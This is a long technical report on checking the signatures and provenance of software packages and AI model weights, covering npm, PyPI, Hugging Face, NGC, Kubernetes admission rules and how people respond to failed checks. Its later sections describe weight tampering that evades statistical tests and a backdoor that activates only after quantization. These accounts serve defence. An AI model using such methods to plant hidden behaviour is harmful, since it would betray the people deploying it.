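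npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, signs every package itself, and publishers can add a provenance attestation. A user checks both with the command `npm audit signatures`, which, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, works only after the packages have been installed. It returns an error if a signature is missing. In the sample output in npm's *Verifying registry signatures*, 1,405 packages pass and the command lists another 235 as having no signature.

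Checking after installation can be too late. npm used to let packages run their own scripts during installation, so a malicious package could do damage before the audit began. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running these scripts unless the project allowed them, and Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) reported the release on 8 July. The audit also depends on what publishers provide, and *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026) found provenance attestations for only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages.

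PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, the year after it stopped accepting PGP signatures. Many projects already used Trusted Publishing, in which an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub logs in to PyPI to publish a release. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that this login gives each release a machine identity that outsiders can verify. The workflow can use the same identity to sign the release, and PyPI (2024) says signing is automatic for projects that publish from GitHub with the standard tool. Publishers soon uploaded more than 20,000 attestations, and Sigstore credits the rapid adoption to signing by default.

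Users got no such default. The specification for attestations, a Python Enhancement Proposal, makes no recommendation on whether installers should verify them. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* reports that neither pip nor uv, a newer installer, checks the publisher identities that a project can record in its lock file (the list of exact package versions to install). Trail of Bits is building a plugin system that would let pip check them.

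For now, a user can run a separate program and tell it which source repository to expect, as PyPI's *Consuming attestations* describes. Someone who knows a project's GitHub page can probably supply that address. But *Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, which describes one such program, warns that pip works out the list of packages again when it installs them, so it may install something the program never verified.

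The table includes two sources of models for comparison.

| System | Ordinary install or download | What the user must do to check the signer |
|---|---|---|
| APT | Refuses unsigned repositories | Nothing, for the distribution's own repositories |
| dnf | Refuses unsigned packages | Nothing, for the distribution's own repositories |
| Docker Content Trust | No signature check | Set an environment variable |
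| npm | No signature check | Run an audit command after installing |
| PyPI, with pip | No attestation check | Run another program and name the source repository |
| NVIDIA NGC | No signature check | Fetch the signature and certificate, then run the signing tool |
| Hugging Face | Compares file sizes | Find the signature and the signer's name, then run the signing tool |

### What model software checks today

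A download program can detect a damaged file without checking who made it. It gets the file's size or hash from the hub and compares that with what arrived. This catches transfer errors, but an attacker who controls the hub can change both the file and its hash, and only a check of the signer can expose that.

Hugging Face's command for downloading a model is `hf download`. Its guide, *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, explains how to choose files, a version and a folder, but has no step for checking a signature. The guide also points to instructions for AI agents that use the program. People and agents who rely on the guide will skip the check because it isn't in the steps.

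The client does detect incomplete files. In *OSError*, a user named superbigtree was downloading Llama 3.1 405B when the client stopped with a "Consistency check failed" message. The disk was full, so one file was 1.3 gigabytes instead of 4.8. The error report in *Solving Interrupted Downloads of Large Models on Hugging Face* shows the same check running inside the client's download function. An attacker can change some of the numbers in a weight file without changing its size, so the altered file would pass this check.

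After downloading a large file, the client stores it under the SHA-256 hash that the hub reported for it. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes how a program should find the stored file by following names and links, without hashing the file again. If someone alters the file on the disk, it keeps its old name, and the program still finds it without detecting the change.

A separate command, `hf cache verify`, compares the stored files with the hub's records. It fails on missing or extra files only if the user adds the options for those checks. The command could expose tampering on the insurance company's own disk, but it would not detect a model that an attacker had replaced on the hub before the company downloaded it, because the company's files would match the hub's records.

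Users can also ask `hf download` for a particular commit, which prevents them from picking up later changes by accident. This would also help if someone else took over a publisher's old name, since the new owner's repository would not normally contain that commit. But a commit hash does not identify a signer, and the user still needs a trustworthy source for it.

The client's behavior also affects other programs. Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, rely on Hugging Face's Python library, and llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, stores files in the same layout. These programs could check signatures themselves when they load a model, but Gan and Ghodsi's remark about existing systems suggests that in 2025 they did not.

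Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for its Llama models, has a command called `verify-download`, which is meant to catch files that the computer wrote to disk incorrectly. Its developers made it separate from the download because checking the 405-billion-parameter model takes several minutes. The command uses MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can construct two different files with the same hash, and the developers note in a code comment that the check is not for security.

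NVIDIA's instructions for NGC leave all of the checking to the user, who installs the signing tool, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the check. Because the certificate also comes from NGC, an attacker who controlled all of NGC could supply an altered model with a new signature and a matching certificate, and the user would see "Verification succeeded". A company can avoid this by getting the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through another channel and keeping its own copy. NVIDIA also advises users to check the hash of the signing tool when they install it, since a counterfeit tool could approve any model.

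### Where a company can put the check

A company that wants an automatic check has to add one, and it could do so at the point where a model first enters its internal store, before any employee can use it. The download software can hash the files as they arrive, which takes almost no extra time, and only one system has to store each publisher's signing account. Pulp, a program for running an internal package registry, works roughly like this for Python attestations. If an attestation has no Sigstore certificate, Pulp checks it against a key the company has configured. If there is no such key, Pulp rejects the attestation, which alerts an administrator who forgot to configure one.

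Checking a model's signature when it enters the store doesn't detect changes that someone makes to it there afterwards. It also misses any model that an engineer in a hurry downloads straight from Hugging Face to a server.

The next opportunity comes when the model is about to start. Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. An admission rule examines each request to start something and can refuse it. Red Hat presented such checks for models as a future possibility in April 2025. By November 2026 there was a working example in Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, which uses the policy tool Kyverno. Mikhalev packages model weights as container images, and his rule admits them only if they

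- come from the internal registry,
- are identified by their hash,
- have a signature made with the operator's key, and
- have a signed bill of materials that declares a licence the company allows.

Because of the last condition, the cluster rejected a model that had a valid signature from the right key. The model's bill of materials declared a GPL licence, and the site allowed only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

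The operator's key belongs to whoever runs the cluster, not to IBM or Meta. The rule therefore shows that someone inside the company approved the model, and it relies on that person having checked the publisher's signature first. This is sensible, because the company can verify IBM's signature once when the model arrives, sign the model with its own key, and have every cluster check for a signature made with that key.

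Mikhalev's rule requires every model image attached to a program to meet the conditions, so a program with no model images attached passes automatically. The rule as he prints it would therefore allow a program to start without a model and then download one from Hugging Face. His own cluster has no route to the internet, which is meant to prevent this, although a way out through DNS, the system that looks up network addresses, stayed open until 20 October 2026. On a cluster with ordinary internet access, the rule would not protect a company against such downloads.

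The last place to check a model is at loading. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry for an attacker who might alter a model on the hub, on its way to the user or on the user's disk. They argue that a model should ideally be checked before every use because insiders can tamper with models too, and they cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. A check at loading can catch changes made at more stages than the other two checks can, but it still depends on the machine that runs it being secure, which Gan and Ghodsi assume. Sentry checks the weights in the graphics processor's memory. Templates and configuration files stay outside that memory, so the company would need another check for them.

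### What a rule needs in order to fail closed

Here is a rule that the insurance company could adopt for its claims tool, in words:

> Start the model only if it comes from the company's model store and has a signature from Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. The signed list of hashes must be the list we recorded when we approved this release. Hash the files the server is about to load, and compare the hashes with the list. If the signature is missing, if any file is missing, changed or extra, or if the check does not finish, do not start the model, and tell the security team.

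The rule describes which models may start and blocks everything else. If it listed what to block, a model from an unfamiliar publisher would get in. It specifies the signer's exact account and provider because a pattern might also match an impostor or, as in the Kyverno bug, let in any signer. The recorded list of hashes prevents an attacker from substituting an older Granite model that also has an authentic signature. The rule requires hashing the files that the server will load, so checking one copy and running another does not satisfy it.

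A missing signature has the same consequence as a bad one, unlike in older versions of RPM, and so does a check that crashes. For example, a trust check in pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, could run out of memory on build machines with a 2-gigabyte limit if a project had about 4,000 packages, according to pnpm. If the deployment script treats a crash as "no problem found", an attacker can get past the check by making it crash.

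The company then has to test the rule on models it should refuse. In normal operation nearly every model is genuine, so a rule that admits everything looks like a rule that works. Mikhalev tests his rule with seven small programs after every change and once a day. One has to start, and the other six have to fail, each for the reason he planned. The six include tests of a model with no signature, one signed with a stranger's key and one with no bill of materials. A test like the one with a stranger's key could have exposed the Kyverno bug if the company's rule used a pattern.

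### How often deployers verify a signed model

Docker's measured verification rate of less than 0.05 per cent is for container images. The evidence for models is indirect. The verification rate depends on how many downloads come with a signature and how often deployers check it. If half of all downloads had signatures and deployers checked a tenth of those, 5 per cent of downloads would be verified.

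The second number is probably low, because neither an ordinary `hf download` nor NGC's command for downloading a model checks signatures. A signature is checked only if a person or company has added that step. Companies with strict rules may check every model they deploy. They could account for many deployment checks while hardly changing the share of all downloads that are checked, so a survey would need to count downloads and deployments separately.

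NVIDIA may be able to use its own records to estimate an upper limit on the share of model copies that users check. Users have to fetch the signature from NGC with a separate command, so NVIDIA could compare signature downloads with model downloads. If users downloaded a model 1,000 times and its signature 30 times, they can't have checked many more than 3 per cent of the copies, apart from any who reused a saved signature. This comparison would not work for Granite, because anyone who downloads the whole folder from Hugging Face gets model.sig with it, whether or not they know what it is.

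### From the engineer to the person who writes the rule

The third prediction from the email studies was that users won't read the results of automatic checks. APT and dnf largely avoid this problem because they stop when a check fails, and the user must take further action to install the package. The prediction applies to software that prints a warning and continues, and to software that records the result in a log. None of the evidence on models tests it directly, because the usual download tools don't print a signature result.

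Python developers face something similar. Until pip can check publisher identities, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook recommends looking for changes to those identities whenever someone updates a project's lock file. According to the handbook, a changed or missing identity should stand out. That may be optimistic, given how many of Garfinkel and Miller's subjects saw a coloured border and did not read the text beside it.

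Somebody has to decide what the software should refuse, and package managers show that this can be awkward. pnpm's "no-downgrade" setting blocks a new version of a package if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for earlier versions. A similar setting for models would block a Granite release that arrived without model.sig. But according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, users have to turn the setting on, although several other protections are on by default. Users can also exempt particular packages, particular versions or everything older than a certain age.

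Some of these exemptions are unavoidable. *Trust policy downgrades* describes the same policy in aube, another package manager, which exempts 12 packages by default because their legitimate releases kept failing the check. The list, headed "Wall of shame", includes chokidar, a popular file-watching package. If an attacker took over one of these packages, the check would not stop the malicious version. aube's developers warn that an exemption doesn't show that a package is safe, and they advise users to exempt a single version where possible. Users then have to review the next version too, which is more work than exempting the package permanently.

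Automation therefore moves much of the problem to whoever writes the rule, but it also leaves people with fewer decisions to make. If the insurance company runs 20 copies of its model and restarts each one every night, that is 7,300 starts a year, and no engineer would check them all by hand. The rule's author has to decide only when the company adopts a new publisher or release, or when a publisher changes its signing account.

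Each decision matters more, though, because a mistake in the rule affects every server, while a mistake in an engineer's command endangers one download. If the rule's author copies in an attacker's account name, all 20 servers will accept the attacker's model every night and report that verification succeeded.

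## What people do when a check fails

Suppose the insurance company's rule blocks the claims model from starting, so the staff can't search old claims. The engineer on duty can leave the model off until a specialist has looked at it, find out which file differs and why, download the model again, or turn off the check. Turning off the check is the fastest way to get the tool working, and nothing bad will follow if the failure had a harmless cause. Even if the rule fails closed, the engineer may be able to turn off the check by editing the rule.

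Downloading again is fairly safe, because the new copy has to pass the same check. The engineer should keep the rejected copy, which may be the only evidence of tampering. If the new copy fails too, the cause is probably not on the company's disk, and the engineer has to investigate. Meanwhile, the company may be able to run the previous release.

There seem to be no published figures on which of these options engineers choose, but researchers have measured the same kind of decision in web browsers, where a person can override a failed automatic check.

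### Certificate warnings in browsers

If a website's certificate fails a browser's check, the browser shows a warning, usually with a way to continue. In recent browsers these warnings fill the whole page, so they are harder to overlook than the coloured borders in the 2005 email study.

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, had 100 people look up information online in a laboratory. Certificate warnings appeared when the participants tried to open their bank's website and the university library's. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, give the shares who continued anyway:

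| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

But in an online survey of 409 people by the same researchers, fewer than half said they would continue after such a warning. The laboratory setting may explain part of the difference. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 46 per cent of their subjects said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In an experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53 per cent of all participants continued to a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did.

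Akhawe and Felt avoided the laboratory by using data from people who had agreed to let Firefox or Chrome report how they used the browser. They collected 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. These are the shares of warnings that people clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

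People heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warnings. So users don't always ignore security warnings, at least when the warnings block the page. The figure for Firefox's certificate warnings is less certain than the others because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing unreleased versions, whereas Chrome's comes from 16.7 million.

### Why Chrome's users clicked through more often

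Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain why people got past Firefox's warnings less often. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84 per cent also made the third. Chrome's warnings about malicious software took more clicks than Firefox's, yet people got past them more often.

Part of the gap comes from which warnings were counted. For some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, Chrome's warnings did not let people continue, and the figures exclude these warnings. If everyone would have turned back from these sites, their exclusion could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who avoided one faulty site and visited another nine times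 would have a click-through rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome.

The design of the warning also mattered. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Google briefly used a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome. The share of warnings that people heeded rose from about 30 to 44 per cent. The team then designed a new warning with simpler text, a bright blue button for going back, and the option to continue hidden behind a link. After its release, the share rose from 37 to 62 per cent. Surveys showed that people still understood the warning poorly, so they were safer because the design made the safe choice easier.

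Developers of signing tools could do something similar. When a check fails, the program could list the files that differ and print the command for downloading them again. The instructions for making an exception could go in a separate manual.

The browser data don't show clearly whether engineers would respond better than the public. In Firefox, Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 58.7 per cent of certificate warnings, compared with 32.5 per cent for Windows users, but the Linux figure comes from only 58 warnings. In Chrome, Linux users clicked through slightly less often than Windows users. With a few exceptions, people who ran the most experimental versions of either browser clicked through somewhat more often than other users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident about their computers' security, or find warnings patronising.

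Familiarity also seems to make people careless. Chrome users clicked through 81.8 per cent of warnings about an unknown issuer, the most common certificate error, but only 57.4 per cent of warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer. They also dismissed the unknown-issuer warnings faster. They clicked the "Help me understand" button on only 1.6 per cent of certificate warnings.

### Developers who turned off the check

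An engineer who edits a deployment script to get past a failed check is acting more like a programmer than a web user. Many programs besides browsers check certificates, and their developers can disable the check in the code. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues found in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* that certificate checking was "completely broken" in many security-critical applications and libraries, including Amazon's Java library for its EC2 cloud service.

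Phone apps had the same problem. CommonsWare's *SSL on Android* (2013) summarises research by Fahl and colleagues, who found that one in six of the Android apps they surveyed ignored problems with certificates. Most of these apps contained a checking routine that did nothing. The researchers also selected 100 apps to test more closely and successfully attacked 41 of them, obtaining credit card details and passwords. Because they selected those apps, the 41 per cent is not an estimate for Android apps in general.

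Developers still turn off certificate checks. daniel.haxx.se's *disabling cert checks* (2025) reports that a search for one common way of doing this in programs that use curl, a library for transferring data, returned 153,000 matches. Some of these may be harmless, for example because the program compares the certificate with a stored copy instead, but a quick look through the results found many that were sloppy. The post also lists security flaws of this kind that became known in 2024.

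None of these counts shows why the developers disabled the check. Some may have been responding to a failure, while others may have wanted to use a test server without a proper certificate and forgotten to restore the check afterwards. Either could easily happen with a model. In a typical Linux deployment script, it takes only a few characters at the end of the line:

```
model_signing verify sigstore ... || true
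```

Adding `|| true` makes the script continue even if the check fails. An engineer might add it on the morning the claims tool is down, intending to remove it later. The program would still check the model every night and print an error if a file had changed, but the script would start the model anyway.

Editing the script does more damage than clicking through a browser warning. Chrome's users had to decide again at each visit, and a bad decision mostly affected the person who made it. Once the script is edited, nobody has to decide again, and the edit affects everyone who uses the claims tool. But a company can find a line in a script more easily than it can find out what its staff click on. It can require a second engineer to approve changes to the script, and its regular tests with models that should fail the check would also expose the edit.

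### Why an untouched model can fail the check

A signature check on a model can fail for several reasons that have nothing to do with an attack. Most of them concern the way the engineer or the publisher handled the files:

| Cause | What the engineer would find | A remedy that keeps the check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody added a file, such as notes or test results | A file that isn't on the signed list | Move the file out of the model folder |
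| Somebody edited a configuration file | One small file has changed | Restore the original and keep local settings elsewhere |
| Git LFS did not fetch the weights | A tiny text file where there should be gigabytes of weights | Fetch the large files and check again |
| The signing tool is a different version from the publisher's | An unknown option, or a bundle the tool can't read | Install the version that the publisher specifies |
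| The model is newer than its signature | Changed files, although the download was complete | Get the files and signature from the same release, or ask the publisher |

IBM's instructions for Granite guard against two of these causes by including Git LFS commands and excluding Git's own files. But they also show how easily versions get mixed up, since the text specifies version 1.0.1 of the signing library and the command below it installs 1.1.1. An engineer who follows the text might get an error that a colleague who copies the command does not.

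The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to tell apart from an attack. If a publisher corrects the weights and forgets to sign them again, the engineer sees changed weights with an old signature. An attacker who replaced the weights and left model.sig alone would produce the same result. Downloading again won't help, because the copy on the hub has the same mismatch. The engineer has to ask the publisher through a second channel and wait for a reply.

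An engineer tired of failures caused by stray notes might tell the tool to ignore every file that isn't on the signed list, but then it would not warn about a planted file either. Ignoring only named files, as IBM's command does, is safer, and keeping notes in another folder is safer still.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 10,000 checks, that harmless faults make 1 per cent of them fail, and that attackers have tampered with one model in every 100,000. The company can expect about 100 harmless failures and 0.1 real ones, so roughly one failure in a thousand is due to tampering. An engineer who assumed every failure was harmless and turned off the check would be right about 999 times in a thousand, and would probably never see a tampered model.

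The odds improve as the company removes harmless failures:

| Share of checks that fail harmlessly | Harmless failures in 10,000 checks | Real failures in 10,000 checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 2 |

The number of attacks is the same in every row. At the first row's rate, the insurance company, with its 7,300 starts a year, would have 73 false alarms a year, or more than one a week. At the third row's rate, it would have less than one a year, and its staff might well treat a false alarm as unusual. The real rate for nightly starts is probably low, because files that passed yesterday will pass today unless somebody changes them. Harmless failures are more likely when an engineer first downloads a model or updates it.

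Web browsing provides a measured example of the first row. In *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?*, Akhawe, Amann and colleagues (2013) recorded the secure connections of about 300,000 people over nine months. Of 3.9 billion connections, 1.54 per cent would have set off a false warning, which is about 60 million warnings, or 200 per person. That total includes problems with images and other parts of a page as well as whole pages. Harmless faults were orders of magnitude more common than attacks.

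The checking software can cause many of the false alarms. Akhawe and colleagues ran the certificates they had collected through Firefox's checking code and through OpenSSL, a common general-purpose library. Firefox's code rejected about 4 per cent of the certificate chains and OpenSSL about 12 per cent. One reason is that browsers store certain certificates from earlier visits and can use them to fill gaps left by badly configured websites. A signing tool could likewise detect a Git LFS placeholder and report that the weights are missing instead of a mismatch.

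Better error messages have much the same effect as fewer failures. If the engineer can trace 95 of the 100 harmless failures to a stray file or a missing download, only five remain unexplained. About one unexplained failure in 51 is then real, which is enough to justify an hour of a specialist's time. The calculation assumes that an attacker can't disguise altered weights as one of the obvious faults, which seems reasonable for a missing download but less so for a stray file.

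### How model users treat other security warnings

Few people check signatures on models, so the closest evidence about model users comes from other safeguards. Some models come with their own Python code because the standard software doesn't support their design. To load one with Hugging Face's Transformers library, a user has to set `trust_remote_code` to `True`. The code can then do anything the user's own programs can do.

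*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 per cent of the total, including those of well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. The study also examined more than 600 discussions of this option and a similar one. Many users wrongly believed that the option only lets the library load a description of the model, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version. Hugging Face displays a warning about the option, but not next to the sample code that people are likely to copy from model pages.

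Turning on the option differs somewhat from overriding a failed check, because these models may not work without it and most of their publishers are presumably honest. Some developers in the discussions refused to turn it on and instead downloaded the model's files and edited them by hand. This was cautious, but it would make a later signature check fail, because the edited files would no longer match the publisher's list.

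People also keep using models that a security scanner has flagged. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had marked as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 projects. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and had more than 655,000 downloads.

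These numbers don't show how many developers saw a warning and ignored it. Some may have written their code before the scanner flagged the model, and the most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A program that loads a model by name doesn't display the warning on the model's page. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller set of projects and found 533 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could let the file run hidden instructions. In 272 of these, the loading function had no protection the developer could have used. In the other 261, the developer had turned the protection off or not asked for it. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's hash or origin.

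People seem to trust a safeguard that has a reassuring name. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the subject was security. Respondents were shown code for loading a model with Keras, a machine-learning library. When an option called `safe_mode` was off, 83 per cent worried that the model might run harmful code, compared with 15 per cent when it was on. The researchers had found ways to bypass this option, which the developers have since fixed. Google's security team told them that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

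Thirty-nine of the 53 also said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face. But when Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files there, the scanners labelled some harmless models "Unsafe" and two harmful ones "Safe". An engineer whose signature check has failed might see the label "Safe" on the model's page and use the downloaded copy anyway. That would be poor reasoning even if the scanners never made a mistake, because the label describes the hub's copy, and the failed check means the engineer's copy may be a different file.

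## Checking converted models and training artifacts

Suppose the insurance company also wants its claims model on the laptops of staff who visit damaged houses. A Granite model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, too much for many laptops. A quantized copy at about 4 bits per weight takes little more than a quarter of that. The engineer finds one on Hugging Face in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models. IBM's signature check will fail on this copy even if its maker was honest, because the file isn't on IBM's signed list.

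Many people who run models use files that the original publisher never signed. These include quantized copies, fine-tuned models (trained further on extra data) and merged models (which combine the weights of several others). The PGP studies did not examine this difficulty. In their email experiments, a genuine signature covered the exact message on the screen.

### From the dataset to the laptop

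Google (2025) describes three stages in building an application on a large model. One team trains the model, a second team fine-tunes it for a particular task, and the result then goes into the application. Quantization adds another stage, often carried out by a stranger to both teams. For the file on the laptop, the chain looks like this:

1. People collect training data. Whoever compiled each dataset could sign it.
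2. IBM trains the model and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The training team could sign each one as it saves it.
3. IBM releases the finished weights and signs them. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check this signature.
4. Another team may fine-tune the weights or merge them with others. That team could sign the new model.
5. A converter (whoever makes the quantized copy) changes the weights to the GGUF format, still at full precision. The converter may then run the model over sample text to measure which weights matter most, and save the measurements in a calibration file.
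6. The converter quantizes the weights and could sign the result, along with the calibration file.

The Coalition for Secure AI wants everyone who retrains, fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model to check the signature on the model they started from and sign the result. If everyone did this, the engineer could trace the laptop's file back to IBM through a series of signatures, but would still have to trust each signer's account of what they did to the model.

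### Can anyone rebuild a quantized copy?

An outsider could check the converter's work by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported how often the published information makes this possible. They took the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads over 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198. From each they chose one file and read its header, the part at the beginning that describes the contents. To pass, a repository had to provide

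- the full-precision weights that the converter started from,
- the version of the conversion program,
- the calibration file, if there was one, and
- the environment in which somebody had built the conversion program, such as the compiler and its settings.

None of the 198 passed, partly because GGUF has no field for the environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, which publishers write to describe their repositories. Nineteen cards gave the version of llama.cpp used for the conversion, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor.

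The original weights and calibration files were easier to find, and an outsider could retrieve them for 148 of the 198 repositories. That number is an upper bound, because the weights found for a fine-tuned model may be those of its parent model. The number fell to 111 when the repository itself had to contain full-precision GGUF weights.

The zero does not mean that these files cannot be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories by the publisher bartowski, who discloses more than most. They compared only the weights, because the conversion program writes the calibration file's path on the computer that ran it into the header. The table shows how many of the eight files they rebuilt exactly on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and on arm64, the type in recent Macs.

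| Information used | x86 | arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and the files it offers | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the precision of each part | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the right compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

This publisher had kept some parts of the model at a higher precision than the standard recipe does, although a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests one precision throughout. Anyone can read the precision of each part from the header of the published file. On x86, supplying the compiler setting made no difference because the default was already right.

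The same method worked for a Granite model. Using only the model card and the files it provided, Liu and Tsai reproduced 263 of the 363 tables of weights in bartowski's Q4_K_M copy of granite-4.2-3b. When they also had the precision of each part, they reproduced all 363.

Only one file could not be rebuilt on either processor. It came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapted itself to the machine it was built on, and none of the six builds tried produced a match. Two more files failed on arm64, each because of a single table in which the stored codes differed but represented the same numbers.

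They could not recreate a calibration file either. Starting from the same weights and sample text, they got different values for all 186 entries. The typical difference was only about 1 part in 18,000, but quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. A verifier therefore needs the converter's own calibration file.

Liu and Tsai show only that someone willing to guess the environment could rebuild at least 3 of the 198 files they selected. The true number may be much higher, but finding out would require trying every repository whose sources are available. Their trial covered only llama.cpp conversions, which run on ordinary processors, and only one publisher's copies of Qwen and Granite models. Some other quantization methods run on graphics processors, where results may be harder to reproduce.

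### How a compiler setting changes the weights

A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can handle a multiplication followed by an addition or subtraction in two ways. The instructions can round after each operation, or they can combine the two and round only at the end, which is called floating-point contraction. For example, if a calculator keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, rounding after the multiplication gives 5.61 and then 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. The second answer is more accurate, but neither is a malfunction. In Liu and Tsai's tests of recent versions, the compiler used contraction by default on arm64 but not on x86.

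The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale, and replaces each weight with a small whole number. Multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. The quantizer tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and this affects the numbers stored for the whole block.

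Liu and Tsai quantized a model with 1.5 billion parameters on both types of processor. With the default settings, three of the four formats differed between the two. In one, 0.22 per cent of the weights differed, and a standard measure of how well the model predicts text barely changed (10.750 against 10.744). But even one changed weight gives the file a different hash. When they turned contraction off, all four formats matched. A developer proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp turn it off for everyone, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

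Other software has the same problem. *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, a bug report from the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, describes outputs that stopped matching on Macs after Apple's compiler began enabling contraction by default.

Liu and Tsai insist that a converted model match the rebuilt copy exactly, because they found that an attacker could hide changes within an allowance for harmless differences. If the verifier doesn't know which environment the converter used, about 2 million small changes scattered through the 1.5-billion-parameter model would pass their statistical test. An attacker who chose the changes carefully needed far fewer. By slightly altering the weights for a single word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistics detected the alteration. The same method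 failed on another of their prompts.

### What the converter's signature leaves open

If bartowski signed the Granite copy, the signature would reveal whether a hub or mirror had swapped the file. It would not show that the file came from IBM's weights, because a dishonest converter could also sign a backdoored copy.

The engineer would therefore have to trust the converter as well as IBM. The engineer's company may know IBM as a supplier and have a contact there, but the converter may be a volunteer known only by a username.

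Even an exact rebuild doesn't prove that the copy is safe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the publisher prepares full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantizes them to GGUF. An honest converter can therefore produce a harmful model, and anyone who repeats the conversion will get the same one. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a small model and did not get a working attack, but they describe that run as preliminary. They also warn that a converter could deliberately choose a harmful calibration file, which a rebuild would use too.

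### Four ways to connect the copy to the original

The proposed remedies differ in whom the deployer still has to trust, and some extend more easily to fine-tuned models than others.

| Remedy | Whom or what the deployer still has to trust | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| The original publisher signs quantized copies | The publisher | Only those that the publisher makes |
| The converter signs a statement of inputs and settings | The converter, unless somebody tests the statement | Yes, if the team that fine-tuned the model signs one |
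| Outsiders repeat the conversion | At least one honest person who repeats it | Only if somebody can repeat the training exactly |
| Trusted hardware vouches for the conversion | The hardware and the conversion program | Possible, but harder for large training runs |

The first remedy is the easiest for the engineer, because the check is then the same as for the original weights. IBM already makes its own copies of selected Granite models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts each language model into up to 15 formats and tests that the copies run in llama.cpp. It is unclear whether IBM signs these copies, so the engineer would have to look for a signature beside each one. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in NGC, which would include any quantized ones. But publishers will not make every copy that people want. IBM converts only certain models, such as those that a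 partner's service can run or that a public tutorial uses.

For copies made by other people, Liu and Tsai propose a signed statement that lists the hashes of the original weights and the calibration file, the precision of each part, the environment, and other components such as the chat template. General formats for such records already exist. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) mentions in-toto, which links signed records of successive steps, and SLSA, which grades how far people can trust the record of a build. According to Liu and Tsai, SLSA has room for everything a converter would need to state but does not require converters to include it.

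Sharif (2026) proposes a more specific format in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The draft has no official standing yet. A converter would sign a quantization statement containing the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion program, and the size of the error in each layer. Verifiers could then reject copies with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai point out that the carefully chosen alterations they tested would pass a check like this. The hash of the program also doesn't help somebody with a different type of processor build an equivalent program. The March 2026 version of the draft gives a nine-step procedure for tracing a model's output back to its training data, but none of the steps checks the quantization statement.

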